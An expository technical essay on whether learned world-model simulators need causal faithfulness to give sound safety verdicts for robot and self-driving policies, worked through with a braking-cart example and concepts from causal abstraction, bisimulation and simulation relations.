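# Does a learned simulator need to be causally faithful to give safe verdicts?

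## Learned simulators, declared tasks and safety verdicts

A learned simulator is a computer model trained on recorded data to predict what a real system will do next, given the system's history and an action. Many researchers call it a world model, and engineers sometimes call it a surrogate. The real system might be a robot arm, a car in traffic or a character in a video game. A policy, which can be a rule, a program or a trained network, chooses the action at each moment. The simulator predicts the outcome of the policy's first action, the policy chooses its next action based on that prediction, and so on. This produces an imagined run, or rollout, without operating the real system. Developers of robots and self-driving cars now use such runs to help decide whether a policy is safe to release.

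Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, write the general form in two steps. An encoder compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal description *z*, the latent state. The model then supplies a probability distribution

*p*(*z*′, *o*′, *r*, *c*, *d* | *z*, *a*)

over the next latent state *z*′, the next observation *o*′, a reward *r*, a safety cost *c* and an event marker *d* (a collision, say, or the end of the run), given the action *a*. Particular models leave some of these out. Nothing guarantees that *z* holds everything that matters physically. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward, Wang and colleagues point out, and still differ in a variable on which the choice of a safe action depends.

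### Training, and three uses

Training adjusts the simulator until its predictions match recorded experience. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), some developers train the simulator and the policy together, while others fit the simulator to real data, improve the policy on imagined rollouts, then update the simulator on what the improved policy does. The recorded experience often comes from people. Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, was trained on 2,500 hours of human play with every key press and mouse movement recorded, according to a revised version of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

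The largest simulators are first trained on general video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) further trained the text-to-video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The adapted model takes the current camera images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the frames that should follow. Waymo (2026), the self-driving car company, similarly adapted Google DeepMind's general world model Genie 3 and trained it to produce lidar data (laser measurements of distance) alongside camera images.

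An agent can use such a model to plan, by simulating several action sequences and choosing the best one before it acts. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) gives a small example from the game Flappy Bird, in which the model simulates different sequences of flaps from the same starting history and predicts that one ends in a collision.

Another use is to train the policy itself on imagined experience. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 this way in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, and it became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without any practice in the game. The finished policy may no longer use the simulator, but it can retain behaviour learned from the simulator's mistakes.

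In the remaining use, engineers run a policy inside the simulator to judge whether it does harm. Choromanski and colleagues generated edited scenes with hazards in them and ran their robot policies there. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still inside. The team then rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

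The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a single simulator can be used both to update a policy and to audit the result. This is convenient but somewhat worrying, because a policy that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator will look good in any test that contains the same error. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat the value of a simulated test as depending partly on how independent the simulator is of the policy.

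### Why test safety in a simulator at all

Some real tests are too dangerous to run. Testing whether a household robot will put plastic on a hot stove or leave broken glass on the floor means setting up the stove or the glass with a robot, and perhaps a person, nearby. Even harmless trials are slow and expensive. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of using world models to evaluate robot policies, gives this as the main reason to look for a substitute, though it acknowledges that real trials remain the most trustworthy evidence.

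Rare hazards also pose a statistical problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. If the chance of a fatal crash is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance drops below 5% only after about 275 million miles, the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the RAND analysis. Under other assumptions, the distance can reach hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock expected the fleets of 2016 to need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the required distances.

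Fleets have since grown, and Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo drove 50 million miles in the latest quarter. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half. But the article also notes that Waymo still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. The cars also drove these miles after release, and their software changed during that time. Waymo treats the road record as retrospective validation and judges readiness through its safety case, a structured argument backed by several kinds of evidence.

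Simulation is part of that evidence. Waymo's simulator can generate a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way or an elephant in the road, which a fleet would almost never record in useful numbers. It can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, to check whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding.

### What changes when the simulator is learned

Engineers used simulators for safety testing long before simulators could be learned from video. To build the older kind, people write down the equations of motion, the sensor models and the traffic rules, and they can check each against physics or measurements. This takes a lot of work, because every laptop and pair of scissors needs its own digital model, cloth and liquids are hard to simulate accurately, and making the simulated images resemble real camera images can take months. A learned simulator avoids most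 of this work because it has learned the appearance and behaviour of many objects from data.

With a learned simulator, testers can no longer check each part separately. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, describe the change as an inversion of trust. Classical testing puts an untrusted policy into a trusted simulator, whereas a learned simulator used to judge a policy is itself an unverified product of training. Its assumptions concern data. For instance, much of the recorded driving comes from human drivers, who rarely take the actions that a strange new policy might take.

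The gap between a generated world and the real one can be measured where real trials are possible. Choromanski and colleagues, for example, ran more than 1,600 real trials to compare with their simulated ones. Oefinger and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they call the gap immeasurable because no recording exists of a future that the model has made up. But the hazards that led people to use simulation are ones they can stage only rarely or not at all.

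Current models also have visible faults. The rollouts of Choromanski and colleagues last eight seconds, and in one of them an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. In October, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, a successor to the model under Waymo's simulator, with more advanced physics. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page still lists objects that fail to persist, details that drift over time, and a limit of a few minutes of interaction. A vanishing object is a more serious fault in a driving test than in a game, because it could be a pedestrian.

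### The declared task

Every simulator is wrong about something, so we can't judge whether one is accurate enough until someone has written down what it is for. This written statement, called the declared task, specifies the policies under test, the conditions they will meet, the time horizon, the safety property and the error tolerance. A safety property requires that a specified bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability.

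A cart makes a convenient example. It rolls towards a line on the floor at *v* = 3 m/s, and its policy is to brake hard at a fixed point 1.2 m before the line. Friction has to absorb the cart's energy of motion: ½*mv*² = μ*mgd*, where *m* is the mass, μ the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, *g* = 9.8 m/s² the acceleration of gravity and *d* the stopping distance. The mass cancels, which leaves

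*d* = *v*² / (2μ*g*).

On a dry floor with μ = 0.6, the cart stops in 0.77 m, 43 cm short of the line. On a wet floor with μ = 0.3, it needs 1.53 m and stops 33 cm past the line. It stops right at the line when μ ≈ 0.38. A declared task for the cart might read as follows.

| Part | For the cart |
|---|---|
| Policies | Full braking from a fixed point 1.2 m before the line |
| Conditions | Approach at 3 m/s on a dry floor |
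| Time horizon | From the start of braking until the cart stands still |
| Safety property | The front of the cart never crosses the line |
| Error tolerance | The simulator may never wrongly pass a policy; it may wrongly fail one in ten |

Small changes to these entries can change the verdict. If the conditions included the wet floor but the horizon were only half a second, even a flawless simulator would pass the policy, because the cart does not reach the line until 0.55 seconds after the brakes go on.

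### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A simulator's verdict is its answer, safe or unsafe, for a given policy under the declared task. Suppose someone trains a simulator only on runs from the dry floor, with no input for the state of the floor. It learns that the cart stops about 0.77 m after braking. For a cart on the wet floor, it predicts the same distance and returns "safe", but the real cart crosses the line. This is a false-safe verdict. A simulator trained only on the wet floor would give a false alarm on the dry floor, returning "unsafe" for a cart that stops with room to spare.

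A simulator is sound for a declared task if it gives no false-safe verdict within that task. The simulator trained on the dry floor is therefore sound for the task in the table but unsound for any task that adds the wet floor, even though the simulator itself is the same in both cases.

False alarms and false-safe verdicts differ in how much harm they do and in how people discover them. After a false alarm, the engineers look again, run a real test or move the braking point, which takes time and money. After a false-safe verdict, they release the policy and may discover the mistake through an accident. If a false-safe verdict does *K* times as much harm as a false alarm, and a policy that has passed still has a probability *q* of being unsafe, then releasing it does less harm on average than holding it back only if *q* is below 1/(*K* + 1). With *K* = 1,000, that threshold is about one in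 a thousand.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, however. A simulator that returned "unsafe" for everything would be sound but useless. False alarms can also lead to deaths. According to company figures reported by Clubic, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in five American metropolitan areas. On those figures, a false alarm that kept such cars off the road would have led to more injuries. An error tolerance should therefore limit both false alarms and false "safe" verdicts, even if it is far stricter about one.

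### The question, and where it comes from

A simulator is causally faithful if it reproduces the real system's cause-and-effect mechanisms, and hence its response to every intervention on them. An intervention sets something from outside, for example by wetting the floor. Is causal faithfulness necessary or sufficient for sound verdicts, and for which declared tasks do the answers hold?

The cart example casts doubt on a simple yes to either of the first two questions. The simulator trained on the dry floor does not represent friction, yet it is sound on that floor. A simulator with the correct law of friction will wrongly pass the policy if its user enters "dry" when the floor is wet. But one policy on one floor is an easy case, and there is a serious argument on the other side. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that a predictive model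 may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, while a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety. Zou concludes that assurance often needs causal reasoning because conditions change after a system is tested.

The idea of judging a simulator against a task comes from engineering. Safety-critical industries use verification, validation and accreditation to establish whether a simulator's outputs represent reality well enough. As Oefinger and colleagues explain, accreditation requires sufficient fidelity for a declared intended use, not the greatest possible realism.

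A similar problem arose in speculation about advanced AI. In *Faithful simulation* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined asking a powerful AI to scan a human brain and run it as a program. The program could not reproduce the brain's behaviour exactly, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic. Yudkowsky called a simulation adequate if using it in place of the original, for whatever purpose one had, gives an expected value within some small ε of the original's. Adequacy therefore depends on what people want the simulation for. A slight error in modelling serotonin that turned the person into a psychopath would make the simulation inadequate, but an error in whether the total number of synapse firings was odd or even would not matter.

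Yudkowsky hoped to avoid listing everything of value by finding a simpler standard, "faithfulness", that the AI could check on single neurons and small groups of them. Causal faithfulness appeals to a safety engineer for the same reason, because if every mechanism is right, perhaps nobody has to foresee every use. Yudkowsky also saw that checking only small parts is dangerous because tiny errors add up when they all point the same way. If a simulator of the cart on the wet floor works in steps of a hundredth of a second and removes 1 cm/s too much speed at each step, the predicted stopping distance falls from 1.53 m to 1.14 m, and an unsafe policy passes. Errors of the same size but random sign would typically shift the distance by about 6 cm, and the verdict would stay "unsafe".

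## What "equivalent" and "causally faithful" can mean

The simulator trained on the dry floor predicts the cart's stopping distance correctly but contains nothing that corresponds to friction, so whether it is equivalent to the real cart depends on what one compares. Researchers in reinforcement learning, computer science and causal inference define equivalence differently. Only some of their definitions guarantee a correct safety verdict, and even some that sound demanding do not.

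### Runs, steps and values

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) compares four standards for a simulator. In its setting, a state *s* contains everything about the present that affects the future. When the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, the real system moves to state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and the simulator does so with probability *P̂*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Each step earns a reward, and the value *V*(π) of a policy π is its average total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

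Trajectory matching compares whole runs. For every policy under consideration, the simulator must generate each possible sequence of states and actions about as often as the real system does. Anything calculated from a run then comes out right, including quantities nobody thought of when the simulator was built. Dann and colleagues associate this standard with the ideal of a "digital twin" and consider it infeasible for large systems.

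One-step matching compares *P* with *P̂* at individual states and actions. If they agree exactly wherever the policies can go, whole runs agree too, because a run is a chain of steps. But developers usually know only the average error over the states that some policy visited. If a cart always brakes 1.2 m before the line, recordings of it don't show what it would do if it accelerated there.

Policy-value matching requires only that |*V*(π) − *V̂*(π)| ≤ ε for every policy π in a chosen class, where *V̂* is the value in the simulator and ε a small tolerance. To show how much weaker this is than trajectory matching, Dann and colleagues imagine an environment where a television in the background shows random static that affects nothing. A simulator that leaves out the static does badly on trajectory matching, since every real recording contains it. But the simulator gives the correct value for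 every policy, and Dann and colleagues prefer it to one that uses its limited capacity to model the static. Their argument assumes that the policies ignore the screen. A robot that acts on camera images has the static in its input, and a trained network might react to it.

Optimal-value matching requires only that the best achievable value be the same in the simulator and in reality. Suppose a cart scores 1 for staying behind the line and 0 for crossing it. On the wet floor, where it needs 1.53 m to stop, braking 2 m before the line scores 1 and braking 1.2 m before it scores 0. The simulator trained on the dry floor gives both policies a 1. The best score is 1 in both the simulator and reality, so the simulator meets the standard even though it passes an unsafe policy. Dann and colleagues reject this standard for much the same reason, since it allows arbitrary errors about every option except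 the best.

Even policy-value matching depends on which policies are in the class. Dann and colleagues state that if a simulator gives the right value for every deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, it also gives the right value for every random policy that looks only at the current state. This is true for a single decision but not for a sequence of them. Suppose a robot next to a person either waits or swings its arm at each step, and a swing hits the person. In reality, waiting changes nothing, but in the simulator, waiting once switches the robot off for good. In both, a policy that always waits never hits the person, and one that always swings hits the person at once. But over 100 steps, a policy that swings with a probability of 1% at each step hits the person with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in reality and 1% in the simulator. A test policy that waited once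 and then swung would have exposed the fault.

### From values to verdicts

A safety verdict compares a probability with a limit. Let *p*(π) be the real probability that policy π causes the bad event within the time horizon, *p̂*(π) the simulator's prediction, and δ the highest probability that the safety property allows. The simulator returns "safe" when *p̂*(π) ≤ δ. It has verdict equivalence with the real system if, for every policy in the declared task,

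*p̂*(π) ≤ δ if and only if *p*(π) ≤ δ.

Soundness requires only one direction: if *p̂*(π) ≤ δ, then *p*(π) ≤ δ.

A simulator can be verdict-equivalent and still make large errors. If the limit is 1%, a simulator that predicts 0.1% for a policy whose real rate is 0.9% is wrong by a factor of nine but still returns the correct verdict. A simulator that predicts every *p*(π) exactly always gives the correct verdict, but one that is off by up to ε can give the wrong verdict for policies near the limit. Its users can keep it sound by passing only policies with *p̂*(π) ≤ δ − ε, but this causes more false alarms.

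Matching some other value may not help at all. Suppose the cart brakes 1.2 m before the line and the floor is wet on one run in ten. Its safety margin, the distance left before the line, is 43 cm on a dry floor and −33 cm on a wet one, which averages 35 cm over all runs. A simulator that predicts 35 cm every time gets the average right but never predicts a crossing. Dann and colleagues mention the option of replacing random rewards with their averages as a convenience of their framework, but for a safety property this can remove the accident from the simulator's predictions.

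### Bisimulation

Bisimulation is a standard way in computer science to express that two systems behave alike although their insides differ. It pairs states of one system with states of the other. Paired states must have the same labels, such as "collision" or "no collision", and any action must lead both systems to paired states with the same probabilities. Someone who can only choose actions and read the labels therefore can't tell the systems apart.

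Dann and colleagues describe the simulator without the static as a bisimulation of the real environment. The pairing links each simulated state to all the real states that differ from it only in what is on the screen. As long as the labels record the bad event, a bisimulation guarantees the right verdict for every policy that doesn't use the ignored details. (A one-way version, the simulation relation, lets the simulator make extra moves of its own and can be enough for soundness.)

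The guarantee covers only the actions that went into the pairing. A simulator can be a bisimulation of the cart on the dry floor and still go wrong once someone wets the floor. Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, therefore add interventions to the description of a system. Each component follows a rule that depends on other components, and an intervention replaces that rule. In one of their examples, one component cycles through three behaviours, and a neighbouring component changes only during the second. Holding the cycle at its first behaviour also stops the neighbour from changing. A simulator that changed the neighbour on a timer might look right until someone intervened.

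### Pearl's three levels

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about causes into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer from an observation, such as that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if we did something, such as double the price. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

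The cart shows how the first two levels come apart. Suppose that a human driver brakes 2 m before the line when the floor is wet and 1.2 m before it when the floor is dry, and that each floor makes up half of the recorded runs. No recorded cart ever crosses the line. A simulator trained on these runs without the state of the floor learns that

*P*(crosses | brakes at 1.2 m) = 0.

But a policy that always brakes at 1.2 m will cross on every wet run, so

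*P*(crosses | do(brakes at 1.2 m)) = ½.

The "do" in the second line marks an intervention, which a structural causal model defines exactly. The model has one equation for each variable, which calculates the variable from its causes and from background conditions set outside the model. The intervention do(*X* = *x*) replaces the equation for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other equation unchanged. For the cart, this removes the driver's habit of braking early on wet floors and keeps the physics.

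A simulator can predict the effect of every intervention correctly and still get counterfactuals wrong. Suppose a cart can run either of two braking programs, A and B, and each leads to a crash on half of all runs. In one possible world, a hidden fault makes the same runs crash under both programs. In another, a run crashes under A exactly when it would have been fine under B. Experiments give the same crash rates in both worlds, but after a crash under A, B would have prevented it only in the second. No experiment can distinguish the two worlds, because nobody can repeat the same run with the other program. A verdict about crash rates doesn't require knowing which world is real, but an accident investigation might, and Waymo's practice of replaying a recorded drive with a different decision does.

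Pearl concludes that information from a lower level alone cannot answer a question at a higher level. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) adds the qualification "in general". There would be an exception if nothing influenced both the braking point and the outcome, because seeing and doing would then give the same probability.

### Simplifying without getting causes wrong

Every simulator simplifies, and the theory of causal abstraction asks when a simplified model still predicts the effects of interventions correctly. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare two routes from the detailed system to a simplified outcome. On one route, someone intervenes on the detailed system, lets it run and then simplifies the result. On the other, they translate the intervention into the simplified model and run that instead. The simplified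 model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes always lead to the same place:

τ(*P*^do(*i*)) = *Q*^do(ω(*i*)) for every intervention *i* in a stated set.

Here *P*^do(*i*) is the distribution of outcomes in the detailed system after intervention *i*, and *Q* is its counterpart in the simplified model. The map τ simplifies states, and ω translates interventions. For the cart, *i* might be pouring water on the floor and ω(*i*) might be setting the friction coefficient to 0.3, while τ might keep only the stopping distance from the run. The condition holds for this intervention if measuring the real cart and calculating with the formula both give 1.53 m.

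Total cholesterol is an example of a simplification that fails. Rubenstein and colleagues start from the view that LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease while HDL cholesterol protects against it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, with opposite effects on the heart. A model that contains only the total has to predict the same effect for both.

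Whether the condition holds depends on the stated set of interventions. In another example from Rubenstein and colleagues, a room has two light bulbs and a window, and each of the three gives light half the time. The people in the room can't reach the switch, but they can remove bulbs. The room is lit with probability 7/8 when both bulbs are in place, 3/4 when one is gone and 1/2 when both are gone. A simplified model that only counts the bulbs predicts all three probabilities correctly. If someone could switch a bulb on, the room would certainly be lit, but the model would still count two bulbs and predict 7/8.

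Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and the background conditions never vary, two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other. Requiring the definition to hold for every distribution of background conditions (a uniform transformation) rules out that example but not all of them. For example, a brake lamp might follow the brake pedal in one model, while the pedal and lamp have separate switches in another. If the permitted interventions set the pedal in the first model, and set the pedal and lamp to the same position in the second, the models count as equivalent, although only the first contains a causal link from pedal to lamp. They concede that the two models do work the same way under those interventions alone.

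They therefore propose stricter definitions. In a τ-abstraction, how one simplifies states determines how one must translate interventions, so nobody can pick a convenient translation. A strong abstraction must also allow every intervention on the simplified model. This can be too strict. A model that describes a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy has no counterpart for a change in mass alone, so it isn't a strong abstraction of a model with velocity, height and mass. It becomes a valid τ-abstraction if interventions on mass alone are excluded.

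In safety testing, the list should come from the declared task and contain the actions available to the policies and the changes in conditions that the simulator is supposed to cover. Dropping variables that seem irrelevant also needs a test. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tried more than thirty metrics on ten systems whose correct simplified explanations were known. Only causal metrics reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when they included interventions on the variables that the explanation had left out.

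### Approximate and robust versions

Exact agreement is rare. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for controlling them. Their approximate version of causal abstraction measures how far apart the results of the two routes are.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, illustrates this with a language model that simulates a fair coin. A model that answers "heads" with probability 0.51 and "tails" with probability 0.49 fails the exact condition but passes if the tolerance is 0.02. The procedure for choosing words also matters, because a program that always picks the most likely word would produce only heads. Simmons defines simulation relative to an observer, who decides which outputs stand for which outcomes and how much error is acceptable. A declared task makes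 these decisions explicit.

When there are many interventions, their errors have to be combined. Beckers and colleagues take the largest, while Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, take an average weighted by how much each intervention matters to the user. Dyer and colleagues trained fast surrogates for an epidemic model in which infection spreads between neighbours on a grid and a lockdown temporarily sets the infection probability to zero. Surrogates trained without interventions could misjudge the effect of such measures, whereas those trained on runs with interventions closely followed the original. They could generate these runs freely because the original model was itself a program.

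An average error may be good enough for choosing a lockdown policy, but relying on it is risky for safety. If the worst possible error is 1, a simulator with an average error of 0.001 over 1,000 interventions could still be completely wrong about one of them.

The background conditions can also change between training and use. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) calls the distribution of these conditions the environment. An exact transformation has to hold in one environment, while a uniform transformation has to hold in all of them, which nobody can establish from data. The paper instead requires agreement in every environment within a set distance of the one observed. If the floor was wet on 10% of the recorded runs, for example, the range might cover environments where it is wet on 5% to 20% of runs. The training method guards against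 the worst environment in this range but averages over interventions to keep the computation practical. A safety case would probably have to check the worst intervention separately.

### Three claims behind "causally faithful"

People who call a simulator causal or causally faithful may be making any of three claims, and much disagreement seems to come from confusing them.

The most modest claim is that the simulator responds correctly to the policy's own actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) writes the target as *P*(*Y* | *H* = *h*, do(*A* = *a*)), the distribution of outcomes *Y* after history *h* when the action is set to *a*. If the state contains everything relevant, this is the same as the one-step matching of Dann and colleagues. If the records omit something that influenced the driver, such as the floor,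 a simulator can fit every recorded step and still get the effects of actions wrong. In the tests in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), a good fit to rewards did not show whether a model responded correctly to actions, so the paper treats this as a property to measure separately. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends comparing the effects of two actions from the same history as one way to check.

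A stronger claim, called interventional consistency, is that the simulator responds correctly to a stated set of interventions. These may include changes that the policy cannot make, such as a wet floor or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The simulator trained on the dry floor can satisfy the modest claim by getting every braking point right on that floor, and still not satisfy this one.

The strongest claim is that the simulator contains the full mechanism. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) defines a causal world model this way, as a learned approximation of the complete structural causal model. Such a model can also answer counterfactual questions by inferring the hidden conditions of a recorded step and then calculating what another action would have done. Only this claim amounts to causal faithfulness in the strict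 sense. A table of measured stopping distances for dry and wet floors at ten speeds is interventionally consistent for those twenty cases, but it contains no law of friction and cannot predict stopping distances for new tyres. More surprisingly, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a simplified model that satisfies the condition of Rubenstein and colleagues even though it has lost a causal link.

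### Faithful latent models

Many learned simulators calculate with a latent state rather than with physical quantities, which makes it hard to say what their mechanism is. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a definition for this case. Let *f* be the real dynamics, so that action *a* turns state *s* into *f*(*s*, *a*). Let *r*(*s*) be the latent state that the model's encoder assigns to *s*, and *f̂* the learned dynamics. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

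1. *f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) for all states and actions.
2. *r* never assigns the same latent state to two different real states.

Condition 1 again compares two routes, and encoding then predicting must give the same result as acting then encoding. This condition alone is too easy to satisfy, because an encoder that turned every state into 0, with dynamics that always predicted 0, would meet it perfectly. Condition 2 rules this out by requiring that the encoder lose no information about the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want a model that can serve any task, and none of the models they examined met this standard, even on simple control problems.

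Condition 2 is stricter than necessary for a correct verdict on a single declared task. If the static is part of the state, the simulator that omits it is unfaithful by this definition. For a correct verdict, it would be enough if the latent state always determined whether the real state was unsafe and the policy used no information that the encoder had discarded. The predicted sequence of safe and unsafe moments would then be correct for any sequence of actions. But the definition is also narrower than causal faithfulness, because it covers only the policy's actions. A model of the cart on the dry floor could satisfy both conditions with only position and speed in its latent state.

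### Agreement at one level without agreement at another

These distinctions would matter less if models that agreed in one respect usually agreed in the others. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examined this in language models to find out whether researchers can study an open model in place of a closed one. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". Then they removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the answer shifted.

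For the typical pair of models, one model's leanings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. For the shifts, the figure was only 45%. Models that gave the same answer often depended on different sentences to reach it. Models that were similar internally didn't necessarily have similar shifts either. Among the open models, attention patterns (how much weight a model puts on each part of its input) matched closely, at about 90%, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's shifts.

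Part of the agreement on answers arose simply because two models that are usually right will usually favor the same answer. When both answered correctly, the gap between the two measures could even reverse. Removing a sentence from a prompt is also a very different intervention from wetting a floor. Still, showing that a simulator matches recorded outcomes, or that its internal variables look sensible, does not show that it responds correctly to interventions.

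The table lists what follows from each relation when it holds exactly.

| Relation | What follows from it | What does not follow, with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching for every policy in the task | One-step matching wherever those policies go; correct values and verdicts | Correct response to new conditions (wet floor) |
| One-step matching wherever the policies go | Trajectory matching | Correct response to new conditions (wet floor) |
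| Bisimulation that preserves the safety label | Correct verdicts for policies that ignore the discarded details | Trajectory matching (television static) |
| Policy-value matching | Optimal-value matching over the same policies; correct verdicts if the value is the probability of the bad event | Correct verdicts if the value is an average margin (the 35 cm cart) |
| Optimal-value matching | Nothing about other policies | Correct verdicts (late braking on the wet floor) |
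| Verdict equivalence | Soundness | Policy-value matching (0.1% predicted, 0.9% real) |
| Soundness | No false-safe verdicts | Verdict equivalence (a simulator that always returns "unsafe") |
| Interventional consistency for a stated set | Correct verdicts if the set covers the task's policies and conditions and the simplification keeps the safety property | Causal faithfulness (table of stopping distances) |
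| Faithful latent model | Correct predictions for every sequence of actions | Causal faithfulness (dry-floor cart with position and speed) |
| Causal faithfulness | Interventional consistency for every set | Correct verdicts if the user enters the wrong conditions ("dry" for a wet floor) |

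## Inaccurate simulators that still give sound safety verdicts

Suppose a simulator of the cart uses a friction coefficient of μ = 0.25 in every run, whatever the state of the floor. In reality, pouring water on the floor doubles the stopping distance at 3 m/s, from 0.77 m to 1.53 m. The simulator misses the effect of this intervention completely and predicts 1.84 m whether the floor is dry or wet. But it overestimates the stopping distance on both floors, so if it returns "safe" for a cart that brakes 1.2 m before the line, the real cart will stop in time on either one.

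The simulator does raise false alarms. At 2.5 m/s it predicts a stopping distance of 1.28 m and rates the cart unsafe, but the real cart would stop in 1.06 m on the wet floor. The simulator passes approach speeds up to 2.42 m/s, while the real cart is safe up to 2.66 m/s on the wet floor and 3.76 m/s on the dry one. Anyone who relied on this simulator would run the cart on a dry floor at less than two-thirds of its maximum safe speed.

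### The simulation relation

Computer scientists have a general way to prove that a simulator errs only on the side of caution. A simulation relation, the one-way version of bisimulation, gives real states partners among the simulator's states. The simulator may have several possible next states for the same action. The relation has to meet three conditions:

1. Every state in which the real system can start has a partner in which the simulator can start.
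2. If *ŝ* is a partner of *s*, and action *a* can take the real system from *s* to *s*′, then *a* can also take the simulator from *ŝ* to some partner *ŝ*′ of *s*′.
3. Every partner of an unsafe real state is unsafe.

To prove soundness, suppose a real run *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ ends in an unsafe state. Condition 1 gives *s*₀ a partner *ŝ*₀ among the simulator's starting states. Applying condition 2 at each step gives a simulator run *ŝ*₀, *ŝ*₁, …, *ŝ*ₙ under the same actions, with each state a partner of the corresponding real state. By condition 3, *ŝ*ₙ is unsafe. Therefore, if the simulator has no unsafe runs, neither does the real system.

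This argument holds even if the simulator's steps don't follow the real causal mechanism. For the cart, let the partners of a real state be all simulated states in which the cart is at least as far along and at least as fast. Both carts start braking at the same point and speed. The real cart then loses at least 2.94 m/s every second and the simulated one only 2.45 m/s, so the simulated cart stays at least as fast and at least as far along until both have stopped. The front of the simulated cart has therefore crossed the line whenever the front of the real one has.

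Whether assuming low friction is cautious depends on what counts as unsafe. Suppose a second cart follows 0.5 m behind at the same speed, brakes at the same moment and needs 1.5 m to stop. On a dry floor, the front cart stops after 0.77 m and the second cart runs into it. In the simulator, the front cart slides for 1.84 m and the second never reaches it. The simulator therefore gives a false-safe verdict for rear-end collisions, even though it is sound for crossing the line.

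A simulator can also be wrong about states that never occur. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies simulators that a language model writes as code from recorded steps. In one test world, any object that tries to enter a certain patch freezes at its last position outside it. No run gets inside, so code with a wrong rule for the inside agrees with every possible recording. Aguilar Martín proves that such an error is also harmless to a planner that uses the code, because the planner never encounters it.

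### When the policy reacts to what it measures

The proof assumed that the real system and the simulator receive the same actions. That holds for a cart that brakes as hard as it can, but most policies choose their actions in response to measurements.

Suppose engineers add an emergency brake that grips a rail beside the track and adds 3 m/s² of deceleration on any floor. It engages, and stays on, if the measured deceleration is below 2.7 m/s² when the wheels start braking. In the simulator, the wheels decelerate the cart at 0.25 × 9.8 = 2.45 m/s², so the emergency brake engages and raises the total to 5.45 m/s². The cart stops in 0.83 m, and the simulator returns "safe". On the real wet floor, the wheels decelerate the cart at 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.94 m/s², so the emergency brake stays off. The cart needs 1.53 m to stop and overruns the line by 33 cm.

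The simulator is as pessimistic about friction as before, but its pessimism now triggers a rescue that doesn't happen in reality. Soundness for a policy that reacts to observations therefore needs a further condition:

4. A real state and its partner produce the same observation.

The policy then receives the same history in both runs, so it chooses the same actions and the same proof applies. If the policy chooses at random, the comparison uses the same random draws in both runs.

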